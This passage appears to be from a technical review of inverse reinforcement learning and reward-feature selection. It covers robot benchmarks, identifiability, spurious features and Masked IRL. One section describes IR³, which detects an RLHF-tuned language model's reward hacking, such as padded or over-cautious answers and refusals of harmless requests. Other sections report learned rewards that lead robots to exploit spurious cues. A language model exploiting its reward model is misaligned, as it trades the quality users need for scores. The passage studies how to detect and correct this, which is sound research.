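The last sum in the formula is zero in a deterministic environment, but in a random one it depends on chance outcomes. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the robot sideways on one step in five. Each gust lowers the log probability by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 compared with a calm step. Over 50 steps, gusts alone give the log probability a standard deviation of 3.9, while the choices of a consistent expert add almost no variation. Sideways speed would then rank near the top, even though the expert has no preference about it.

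Fitting the weights gives some protection. The learner encounters as many gusts as the expert, so the gap in feature expectations is zero and the gust feature's weight does not change. But both algorithms start with random weights between −1 and 1 and have no penalty that shrinks them, so a feature that the robot cannot influence keeps its random weight. This is harmless until the robot moves to a place with a sheltered route, where it can affect how often the wind pushes it. The feature also takes up a place on the list that a relevant feature could have had.

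Comparing the expert with a second agent that acts in the same environment but ignores the reward would in principle remove both problems, because p(s₁) and T cancel in the ratio of the two agents' probabilities for a path. The robot version takes a step toward this by adding paths from a poorly trained agent and labeling them with random values from the lowest tenth of the expert's log probabilities. These paths also help with features on which the expert never varies. An expert who always avoids water has a total of zero for "water" in every demonstration, so only paths from a less skilled agent can show that water matters.

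These extra paths came from 40,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. Judging by the description of the data collection, this was probably the true reward. If so, the selection step used information that would be missing in a real application. The density estimate is another weak point, because a pair of states for a robot with 17 state variables has 34 dimensions, and even a large data set has few close neighbours in such a space. The benchmark tasks are deterministic after a random start, so the experiments do not test how the method handles random transitions.

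### Results on small tasks and simulated robots

The original method succeeded most clearly on CartPole, where the goal is to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. The policy learned with the selected features kept it upright for 455 steps on average, compared with 115 using all the candidate features and 93 using hand-picked features. On two other tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a two-link arm, using all the candidate features worked about as well as using the selected ones.

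The CartPole result is a little puzzling, because a learner that matched the expert on all 14 candidate features would also match it on any subset of them. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations interfered with learning. The learner may also have had difficulty fitting the weights, which would be as much a reason to improve the optimiser as to select features.

The robot version was tried on four standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a two-legged cheetah, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. The true reward favours forward movement and penalises large torques. Baimukashev and colleagues used 100 expert demonstrations for Hopper and 150 for each of the others. They compared the method with the adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL:

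| Task | Weights in the sparse reward | Expert's return | Selected polynomials | State variables only | AIRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 6,806 | 5,514 (81%) | 4,923 | 5,264 | 2,186 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 4,242 | 3,108 (73%) | 1,157 | 1,856 | 872 |
| Hopper | 10 | 2,901 | 2,110 (73%) | 1,222 | 1,289 | 628 |
| Ant | 20 | 1,970 | 2,236 (113%) | 1,681 | −1,189 | −389 |

The polynomials roughly double the return on Walker2d and Hopper compared with a reward that uses only the state variables. On Ant, the learner's higher return is weak evidence that it outperforms the expert, because both returns have standard deviations of more than 900.

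The paper reports that the adversarial methods' reward networks have 609 parameters on every task. A network with 17 inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units has that many, which matches the 17 state variables of HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The same network would have 417 parameters with Hopper's 11 state variables and 929 with Ant's 27. The sparse rewards are far smaller than any of these networks.

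### How strong were the neural baselines?

Taken at face value, the table suggests that selecting features improves imitation. This depends on whether GAIL and AIRL performed as well as they can. Both came from an open-source library called imitation. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, the paper that introduced it, warn that weak baselines can produce spurious positive results, and they publish benchmark scores for comparison. Two other papers test neural rewards on the same robots with very few demonstrations: *f-IRL* (2020) and *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022). Returns as a percentage of each paper's own expert are:

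| Method and source | Demonstrations | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, Ho and Ermon | 4 | 101 | 73 | 101 | 75 |
| GAIL, Ho and Ermon | 25 | 108 | 102 | 100 | 98 |
| GAIL, Gleave and colleagues | not listed | 87 | 99 | 102 | 88 |
| GAIL, *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* | 1 | 65 | 21 | 78 | 19 |
| GAIL, Baimukashev and colleagues | not listed | 32 | 21 | 22 | −20 |
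| AIRL, Gleave and colleagues | not listed | 99 | 27 | 102 | −5 |
| AIRL, *f-IRL* | 1 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AIRL, Baimukashev and colleagues | not listed | 77 | 44 | 44 | −60 |
| MaxEnt with a neural reward, *f-IRL* | 1 | 95 | 88 | 93 | 54 |
| MaxEnt with a neural reward, *f-IRL* | 16 | 91 | 91 | 94 | 81 |
| Selected polynomials, Baimukashev and colleagues | 100–150 | 81 | 73 | 73 | 113 |

The GAIL baseline from 2024 is much weaker than GAIL usually is. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, GAIL reached at least 73 per cent of the expert's return on every task, even with the smallest data set of four fragments of about 50 steps each. Training time may explain part of the difference. Ho and Ermon trained GAIL for 25 million steps, while Baimukashev and colleagues list one million steps for policy training in their own method. They also describe a thorough search for good settings for that method,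 but none for the baselines.

AIRL is a poor standard of comparison because its published scores are erratic and depend heavily on one penalty. The 2024 baseline is better than most on Walker2d. In *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019), AIRL scored about 4 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,566. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) reports a return of −3 on Walker2d for plain AIRL and 3,388 for AIRL with a smoothness penalty, close to the expert's 3,565.

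Episode length also complicates things, because in the standard versions of Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, an episode ends when the robot falls. GAIL's reward, −log D, is never negative, so each extra step adds to the total and the robot is rewarded for staying upright, whatever the demonstrations look like. Gleave and colleagues used fixed-length episodes to remove this effect, and GAIL still did well.

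The most informative comparison is with neural MaxEnt, which learns from visited states in much the same way as the sparse method but uses a network instead of polynomials. With 16 demonstrations, it came 10 to 21 percentage points closer to its expert than the sparse method did on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. This gap is a rough estimate of the performance lost by using the sparse reward, since the experts were not equally good. The experts in *f-IRL* earned nearly twice as much as those in the 2024 paper on HalfCheetah (12,427) and three times as much on Ant. A fair test would train a neural reward on Baimukashev and colleagues' own demonstrations with the same MaxEnt loop. Their results show that a reward with 10 to 20 weights can be enough to train a decent policy from scratch, but not that it leads to better imitation than a neural reward.

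### Reading the HalfCheetah reward

The learned reward for HalfCheetah fits on three lines:

R = s₈ · (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)

+ s₆ · (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)

− 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

Each variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Forward speed, s₈, appears in six of the twelve terms. When the other variables are at their averages, one standard deviation of extra speed adds 1.59 to the reward. Extra speed increases the reward unless s₁₁ is very low, so these terms generally favor moving forward faster. Baimukashev and colleagues checked this by changing the weight on s₈. Doubling it raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the average to 0.09, although speeds varied a lot within each run.

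They also interpret the negative coefficients of s₂ and s₁₆ as a counterpart of the true reward's torque penalty, which is doubtful. The coefficient −0.06 belongs to the product s₁₆s₈, so when the cheetah runs faster than average, a negative s₁₆ raises the reward by as much as a positive s₁₆ of the same size lowers it. A penalty on effort would contain squares, as the term −1.24s₉² does. The state variables do not include torques, so no selection could have found the correct feature.

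The reward has only 12 composite features, but it is not very selective because they use 11 of the 17 state variables. A term such as 0.57s₁s₃ also has no obvious meaning. Across the 150 demonstrations, the learned and true returns had a correlation of 0.78, so the learned return accounts for about 61 per cent of the variation in the true return.

Baimukashev and colleagues argue that a reward based on states alone is robust to changes in how the robot moves, but they tested it only from new starting positions. *f-IRL* learned neural rewards from a healthy ant and used them to train an ant with two disabled legs. The best of these rewards led to a return of 146, compared with 316 for the true reward, which suggests that such robustness is hard to achieve.

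### The fewest features behind a changing reward

Polynomial selection still needs a dictionary and a number of features to keep. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do without both. They study an agent whose preferences change, such as one that explores at first, then looks for water and finally goes home. The reward at time t is

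rₜ(s, a) = α₁ₜu₁(s, a) + … + α_Kₜu_K(s, a)

The features u stay fixed while the weights α change, and the learner knows neither. The goal is to find the smallest K that explains the expert's policy. Searching directly is hard because the unknown features and weights are multiplied together.

Two observations make the problem easier. The first comes from rearranging the soft Bellman equations:

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + Vₜ(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

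Any values V that are zero after the last step yield a reward that explains the policy π. If the learner knows π and T, these equations are linear in the unknowns r and V.

The second observation concerns a matrix with one column of rewards for each time step. If every column is a weighted sum of K features, the matrix has rank at most K, and any matrix of rank K can be written in this form. Finding the fewest features therefore means solving

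minimise rank [ r₀ r₁ … r_{T−1} ] subject to the equations above

T is the number of time steps. Minimising a rank is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues replace it with the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so using the nuclear norm again amounts to an L1 penalty, applied to singular values instead of weights.

For example, suppose two states have rewards of 2 and 1 at one time step, and 2 and x at the next, where x is free. The two columns are multiples of each other only if x = 1. The nuclear norm is 3.61 for x = 0, 3.16 for x = 1 and 4.12 for x = 2, and its minimum is at x = 1. The relaxation does not always find the lowest rank, but a reweighted version, loosely similar to GPIRL's log penalty, gave the same results in these experiments.

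The method uses "feature" in an unusual sense, to mean a list of values for every state and action rather than a property that someone can measure. It counts the parts of a reward that change independently over time, not the properties the reward depends on. If the reward never changes, all the columns are equal and one feature is enough, however complicated the reward is. The highway's police rule would count as one feature, and so would binaryworld's rule about blue cells.

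The features are not unique either. If "home" and "water" explain the expert's behavior, so do "home plus water" and "home minus water". Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before plotting them, which requires knowing the true ones.

Their tests used a grid of 25 cells and 50 time steps, with home and water as the true features. The recovered features were less noisy than those from an earlier method for changing rewards, though that method received far fewer demonstrations. In a transfer test, they learned a reward on the open grid, then added walls or sticky cells and found the best policy for the learned reward. The score is the log likelihood of behaviour that is optimal under the true reward:

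| Policy | With walls | With sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Optimal for the earlier method's reward | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for a constant MaxEnt reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward was nearly as good as the true one. On the grid with walls, both competing methods did worse than reusing the old policy. However, the MaxEnt baseline could not represent changing preferences, even though it was given the true features. The low-rank method also learned from the expert's exact policy.

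With demonstrations instead of an exact policy, each equation becomes a range. The log probability of an action may be off by up to ε/(π̂ − ε), where π̂ is its observed frequency and

ε = √( log(2/(1 − δ)) / 2n )

for n visits to the state at that time step and a confidence level δ. At a confidence level of 0.9999, 100 visits give ε = 0.22, so the bound is useless for an action that the expert takes 20 per cent of the time. Shehab and colleagues measured the effect on a related problem, finding the fewest moments at which the reward changes. With 200,000 demonstrations, they found 1.1 of the five changes on average, and it took 8 million to find all five every time.

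### Recovering a language model's reward

Demonstrations are much easier to collect when the expert is a language model, because researchers can sample as many responses as they like. Developers often tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The language model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is called reward hacking, for instance by writing longer answers instead of better ones.

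Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use inverse reinforcement learning to work out what a model learned to maximise. They compare the model before and after RLHF, under the MaxEnt assumption that

P_after(response | prompt) ∝ P_before(response | prompt) · exp( R / β )

where β controls how far the tuned model may move from the original. This is the comparison with a baseline agent that the robot methods lack. A phrase that was just as common before tuning earns no reward for being frequent. The procedure has five steps:

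1. For each prompt, sample one response from the tuned model and four from the original.
2. Train a reward network to pick out the tuned model's response, by giving each response a probability proportional to exp(R).
3. Split the network's last internal layer into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a large set of learned features while using only a few at a time.
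4. Collect a small set of responses, about 100 to 500, that are known to exploit the reward model. Flag each feature that adds to their reward and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual.
5. Retrain the language model without the flagged features' contribution to the reward, or with a penalty on it.

If the tuned model's response scores 2 and the other four score 0, step 2 gives it a probability of e²/(e² + 4), or 65 per cent. The normalising constant, a sum over all possible responses, cancels out. Step 3 works because the reward is a linear function of the last layer. Splitting the layer into features f therefore splits the reward too:

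R ≈ ω₁f₁ + … + ω_M f_M + constant

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five known reward models, using 50,000 pairs of responses and a reward network with 98 million parameters. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. A new model trained on the recovered reward gained, on average, 94 per cent of the tuned model's true reward. It won 48 per cent of head-to-head comparisons with the tuned model, as judged by GPT-4. These figures describe the reward network before the autoencoder splits it, so they do not measure any loss caused by the split.

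In pairs of one hacked and one normal response, the flagged features' total contribution was higher for the hacked one 86 to 91 per cent of the time. The reward model's own score identified the hacked response in 68 to 72 per cent of pairs, and simple rules such as response length did so in 58 to 79 per cent. Penalising the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent.

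### Are autoencoder features as readable as hand-named ones?

The sparsity in *IR³* applies to each response separately. A few features explain one response's score, but other responses use different features, so the reward as a whole depends on the entire dictionary, which is larger than the layer it came from. A person can read the breakdown of a single score, but cannot read the whole reward function the way they can read BNP-FIRL's nine features for taxi drivers.

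The names also differ in how exactly they define the features. "Colour 1 within 3" has an exact definition that anyone can check in a given cell, whereas an autoencoder feature starts as a direction in a network's internal layer and has to be interpreted. Beigi and colleagues named each feature by collecting the 100 passages that activated it most strongly and asking GPT-4o to summarise what they had in common. For the bias towards long answers, this produced 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

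Such a name describes the strongest examples and may not fit the weaker ones. The passages here also came only from hacked responses. A feature called "unnecessary caveats" may respond just as strongly to necessary ones, and examples in which every caveat was unnecessary would not reveal this. The hacked examples already give the method a good deal of information about what to look for, although Beigi and colleagues write that it finds these patterns without being told. They acknowledge that relying on such examples limits the method's use against kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

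The reduction in refusals is evidence that the flagged features together cause the unwanted behaviour, but not that their labels are accurate. Neither the flagging nor the retraining uses the labels, so the detection scores and refusal rates would be the same even if every label were wrong. A direct test would be to show people only the labels and ask them to predict which new responses activate each feature.

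## 2022 to 2026: When the selected features are spurious

A feature can have an accurate label and still be one the expert never cared about. Selection methods keep any feature that helps explain the demonstrations, and an irrelevant feature can help for several unrelated reasons. More data removes some of the resulting errors and makes others worse, so it is useful to separate the reasons.

### Features that move together

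The simplest reason for selecting a spurious feature is a coincidence in the environment. For example, the only charging pad may be on the only red tile. Similarly, the driver's two routes differed in hours and viewpoints in a fixed ratio. More demonstrations in the same environment do not help.

Other spurious features match the true one by luck. Suppose an expert's choice depends on one yes-or-no feature, and the designer also supplies 50 distractors that vary like coin tosses. Over eight demonstrated choices, a given distractor has a 1 in 128 chance of always matching the true feature or always being its opposite. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 32 per cent, falling to 0.15 per cent with 16 choices. A method that starts with hundreds of candidates and a handful of demonstrations is therefore likely to keep some wrong ones. Ranking candidates by how well they predict common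 behaviour can even select features that the expert has no influence over.

### A missing feature and its proxy

Suppose an expert avoids wet floors, with a reward of −1 on wet tiles and 0 on dry ones, but the robot has no moisture sensor. Most of the water comes from leaking windows, so 16 of the 24 tiles near a window are wet, compared with only 4 of the other 76. The average reward is −0.67 near windows and −0.05 elsewhere, so a learner that can choose only from the supplied features will put its weight on "near a window".

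In this building that is a sensible choice, because it keeps the robot out of most of the water. More demonstrations only strengthen the evidence for it. In a building where the roof leaks but the windows don't, the robot will avoid the windows and drive through the puddles. No sparsity penalty can prevent this, because the right feature is not among the candidates.

### Many rewards behind one policy

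The last problem remains even when every feature is available and the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that, under the MaxEnt model, the rewards that produce a policy π are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γE[ν(s′)] + ν(s)

This is the rearranged soft Bellman equation that Shehab and colleagues used, for a reward that does not change over time. E is the average over the next state s′. The function ν can assign any number to each state because the probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1, which makes the soft maximum over actions equal to ν(s).

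With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n degrees of freedom remain undetermined. For 1,000 states and five actions, a learner has 4,000 known quantities and 5,000 unknown ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also undetermined wherever the expert never goes.

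Requiring the reward to depend only on the state, or on a few features, removes some of this freedom but not necessarily all of it. Suppose a robot waits in a hall, where at each step it can stay or board a cart. The cart takes it through a dark tunnel, then to a charging pad, then back to the hall, one step each. The expert dislikes the tunnel and likes the pad, and γ is 0.9. The following four rewards all make the robot board the cart on 44 per cent of its decisions:

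| Reward | Hall | Tunnel | Pad | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Likes the pad | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Likes the tunnel | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Dislikes the hall | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

The expert's reward is the only one of the four that needs two features. Even with unlimited demonstrations, an L1 penalty would choose the last one, under which the robot boards the cart just to get out of the hall. If a new building has a tunnel that leads back to the hall without passing a pad, the robot will ride through it all day, losing 1 unit of true reward per trip.

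These are different rewards that lead to the same behaviour, whereas the different weights on the pad and the red tile all described one reward.

A learner has to pick a member of the set, and Shehab and colleagues write that there is no general agreement on how. They choose the simplest one, while *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion. Both rules give a definite answer without providing evidence about what the expert wanted.

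An expert who never makes mistakes reveals even less. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a deterministic policy shows which action is best but not how much better it is. If the robot always boarded the cart, a learner that assumed a reward of zero in the hall could infer only that the tunnel and the pad together are worth more than zero.

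### The arm that learned to spin

The most systematic experiments on spurious features use preferences instead of demonstrations. A person looks at two recorded paths, A and B, and says which is better. The usual model of the answer is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the paths. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted neural-network rewards to such data on three simulated robot tasks. They took a good policy, mixed in random actions at rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and recorded 324 paths. The true reward then labelled all 52,326 pairs without error. Finally, they trained a new policy on each learned reward and compared it with one trained on the true reward:

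| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards predicted preferences very well but led to terrible policies. Each learned reward scored its own bad policy higher than the good one, so poor optimisation does not explain the failure. On the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one scored 3.4.

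In that task, a robot has to bring the fingertip of its two-jointed arm to a target. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and on the torques. Eight of the 13 inputs are distractors: the target's coordinates, the joints' angular velocities, and the sines and cosines of the joint angles. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

Tien and colleagues traced the spinning to a slight correlation in the recorded paths between angular velocity and reward. The network gave velocity a small positive slope, which hardly affected its predictions at ordinary speeds. If the slope were 0.05, for example, a speed of 2 would add only 0.1 to the reward at each step, but a speed of 100 would add 5, which could outweigh everything else. The learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but little in the recordings trained it to penalise an arm that was folded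 and spinning very fast.

Removing distractors improved the reaching policy almost in proportion to the number removed, which is good evidence for feature selection in general. An L1 penalty might well have set such a small slope to zero, but Tien and colleagues used only weight decay.

### When the misleading feature is a relevant one

Removing the distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the robot has to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, and the inputs include the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In nearly all the recorded paths, the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference between their positions predicted the reward about as well as the distance did. The learned reward kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's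 head.

Perfect feature selection would have kept this input, because the true reward depends on it. The error is in the shape of the reward. A linear reward would have the same error if the designer supplied the signed difference but not its absolute value.

Tien and colleagues also tested the effect of a missing feature in this task by hiding the information about the food. The success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and the learned reward gave more weight to a joint angle and two action components that are irrelevant to the task. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the hidden information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

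Reward learning failed on the scratching task even with more data, larger networks and no distractors. Performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues added a feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched correctly, much as the number of blue cells would help in binaryworld. HalfCheetah is at the other extreme, since its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs. When trained on all 52,326 pairs, the learned reward was higher for the good policy than for the policy trained on that reward. HalfCheetah is also a standard test for sparse rewards, and these results suggest that it is an easy one.

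### Confusion that varies from run to run

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies the same problem in six small grid tasks designed to contain spurious correlations. "Offline" means that the learner has a fixed set of recorded paths and cannot gather more. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples whenever it moves. Most recorded agents walk to the goal and stop there, so calm water is correlated with success. An agent that learns to value calm water can earn the learned reward by standing still anywhere. In the other tasks, either the goal is usually in the same place during training or most of the keys the agent must fetch are yellow.

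Chen and colleagues limited paths with low returns to a tenth of the data, because failures are expensive to collect in practice. This leaves few examples of an agent standing still in the wrong place, the evidence that would distinguish calm water from the goal.

In their remedy, a person inserts selected paths into a single ranking, starting with those whose position would give the learner the most information about the reward. Since preferences are transitive, a ranking of 30 paths gives up to 435 comparisons from far fewer questions. With the same number of questions, this method had a higher average return than the standard one in all six tasks, but the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in only one. In a separate test with 25 runs for each method, 2 runs failed with the ranking and 6 without it. The standard method needed about ten times as much data to become equally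 consistent.

The failures came from runs that had learned the spurious goal outright, while other runs with the same settings learned the intended one. GPIRL's results can vary in the same way because they depend on its starting point. Training a reward several times and comparing the selected features is therefore an easy way to find some ties, although runs that agree can still be wrong.

### How much of this applies to demonstrations?

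Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations has a safeguard that learning from a fixed set of preferences lacks. On every pass, the MaxEnt loop runs its current policy and compares its behavior with the expert's. If the arm began to spin, the learner's average speed would exceed the expert's, and the next update would lower the weight on speed. With a linear reward, the loop therefore cannot converge to a policy that spins the arm unless the expert also spins it.

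The safeguard may depend on running this loop to the end. Tien and colleagues tried a similar loop with preferences. In each round, they added comparisons with paths from the current policy and briefly retrained both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the policies were still poor.

It also works only in the environment where the demonstrations were given. The reward that penalizes the hall passes every comparison with the expert in the original building. Missing features and changes in the environment should cause as much trouble with demonstrations as with preferences, because neither problem depends on how a person communicates what they want. But the numbers in the table above are a poor guide to how often IRL will fail in its training environment.

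*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* provides direct evidence from IRL. Three groups of experts cross a grid to the same corner by different routes, and one route has far more demonstrations than the others. MaxEnt with a neural network, trained on all the paths together, overfitted to these routes and only partly recovered a meaningful reward. A squared penalty on the weights did not solve this. The proposed remedy keeps the groups separate and adds a penalty for each group e:

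penalty = ‖ μ(expert group e) − μ(learner) ‖²

The network learns the features φ used in these expectations, so the penalty favours features on which the learner can match every group at once and disfavours those that only one group's route passes through. With the penalty, the learned reward reflected all three routes.

The paper also tested rewards for simulated robots after changing the robots' body mass. The penalty improved the resulting policies on three of five robots and did not worsen them on the other two. Its strength was chosen separately for each robot. The method needs experts who share a goal but differ in other ways. If all the experts preferred routes with red floors, the groups would also agree about red floors.

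### Masked IRL

Another way to break a tie is to use information from outside the demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. For each demonstration, the language model GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0).

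The reward is a neural network that takes both the state and the instruction ℓ. Its training minimises the usual MaxEnt loss plus λ times a masking loss:

masking loss = E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ) | ]

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j. The loss is high if changing an irrelevant component changes the reward. It does not penalize reward changes caused by relevant components.

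For a linear reward, adding ε to component j changes the reward by wⱼε, and the average size of this change is |wⱼ|/2. The masking loss is then an L1 penalty on only the components marked irrelevant. If a pad and a red floor always coincide, an ordinary L1 penalty favors neither, but this one favors the relevant feature if the language model correctly marks the other as irrelevant.

Hwang and colleagues simulated people with 242 different preferences about the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. They scored each method by the share of pairs of new paths in which the learned reward was higher for the better path. The main baseline, a reward network that received the instruction as an input but had no masking loss, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. Giving a network the instruction evidently does not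 by itself stop it from using irrelevant parts of the state.

The masks themselves were far from perfect. Precision is the share of the components marked relevant that really are relevant, and recall is the share of the truly relevant components that the language model marked:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous ("Stay away") | 0.531 | 0.910 |
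| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |

With clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant component but also some irrelevant ones. When the instructions were ambiguous, nearly half of the components it marked were irrelevant. For the last row, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposed what the person might have meant. Its proposals included the right meaning 76 per cent of the time. This improved precision considerably but slightly reduced recall. The tests covered only six preferences, each about a single object. Hwang and colleagues also trained the reward on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so the final results with ambiguous instructions somewhat overstate how well the method works.

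### Why deleting masked inputs failed

A simpler design sets every component marked irrelevant to zero. It worked fairly well with perfect masks, although it needed up to a third more demonstrations than Masked IRL. It did badly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

The likely reason is that deletion is permanent. If the mask wrongly removes the laptop's position, the network can never learn to avoid the laptop, however clearly the demonstrations show it. The masking loss only penalizes using the laptop's position, and as with any L1-style penalty, enough evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh it. This explanation is compatible with the perfect recall for clear instructions, because the main comparison included instructions about up to five things at once, where omissions are more likely.

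On a real robot, with human demonstrations and new preferences, the path that Masked IRL ranked highest was closer to the best available path than the baseline's was. The average loss of true reward was 45 per cent lower than the baseline's with the language model's masks and 59 per cent lower with perfect masks.

### Checks for spurious features

Accuracy on held-out data is not a useful check. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, some rewards that predicted 99.5 per cent of preferences correctly led to worse policies than others that predicted 98.5 per cent. Four other checks do better, but they catch different problems:

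| Check | Features that move together | Missing feature | Different rewards, same policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer test | Yes, if the new environment separates them | Yes, if the proxy no longer tracks the missing feature | Yes, if the new environment changes the trade-offs |
| Perturbing one feature | Shows which one the reward uses, not which is right | Shows the proxy, but not what it stands for | No |
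| Varied demonstrations | Yes, if they separate the features | Yes, if no single reward fits them all | Yes, if the environments differ enough |
| Asking the person | Yes | Yes, if the person mentions it | Partly |

A transfer test can expose all three problems but can't show which one is present. A robot that avoids dry windows scores badly in a new building, and so does one that rides through a tunnel with no pad at the end. When nobody knows the true reward, a practical substitute is to collect a few demonstrations in the new environment and check how well the learned reward predicts them.

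Perturbation means changing one feature while holding the others fixed and measuring how much the reward changes. It would quickly have revealed the third colour in BNP-FIRL's objectworld reward, even though that colour hardly affected the transfer scores. Tien and colleagues used a related method, plotting the slope of the reward with respect to each input along a path. In the feeding task, the slope for the spoon's position should have changed sign at the mouth, but the plot showed that it did not. None of the other checks locates an error in the reward's shape as directly.

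Perturbation can only show which features the learned reward depends on, so someone still has to judge whether the expert cares about them. Hwang and colleagues perturbed the irrelevant parts of the state on their real robot and found that Masked IRL's rewards changed less than the baseline's. This confirms that the masking loss worked as designed, but the researchers had to know which parts were irrelevant to run the test.

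Varied demonstrations can prevent errors as well as detect them. Cao and colleagues proved that two policies for the same reward, from environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. Take the robot in the hall again, and assume that the reward depends only on where the robot is and is zero in the hall. The first expert's policy implies that

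tunnel + 0.9 · pad = 0.8

A second, more impatient expert with the same reward and γ = 0.5 boards the cart only as often as a robot with no preferences would, which implies that

tunnel + 0.5 · pad = 0

Only the true values, −1 and 2, satisfy both equations. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two situations are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. Their theorem also allows for no reward explaining both policies, which in practice can be a sign of a missing feature. For example, windows would seem to matter in one building and not in the next.

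### Asking the person

People do not demonstrate everything they care about with equal care. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature two numbers, the weight θᵢ that the person puts on it and the attention βᵢ that they paid to it while demonstrating:

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ) )

Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. If it is zero, the person may be indifferent to the feature or may have been concentrating on something else. A sparse method would drop the feature in either case. Merker and colleagues look for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next, tell the person that the robot is unsure about them, and ask for new demonstrations that take those features into account. This method recovered rewards better than random questions, in simulation and with people teaching a real robot.

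The method is designed to catch relevant features that a learner would ignore, and is less suited to catching irrelevant ones it would keep. If every demonstration ends on a pad with a red floor, neither feature varies much, so the robot has no reason to ask about either. A language model also narrows the list of features beforehand, so the robot may never ask about an unusual preference.

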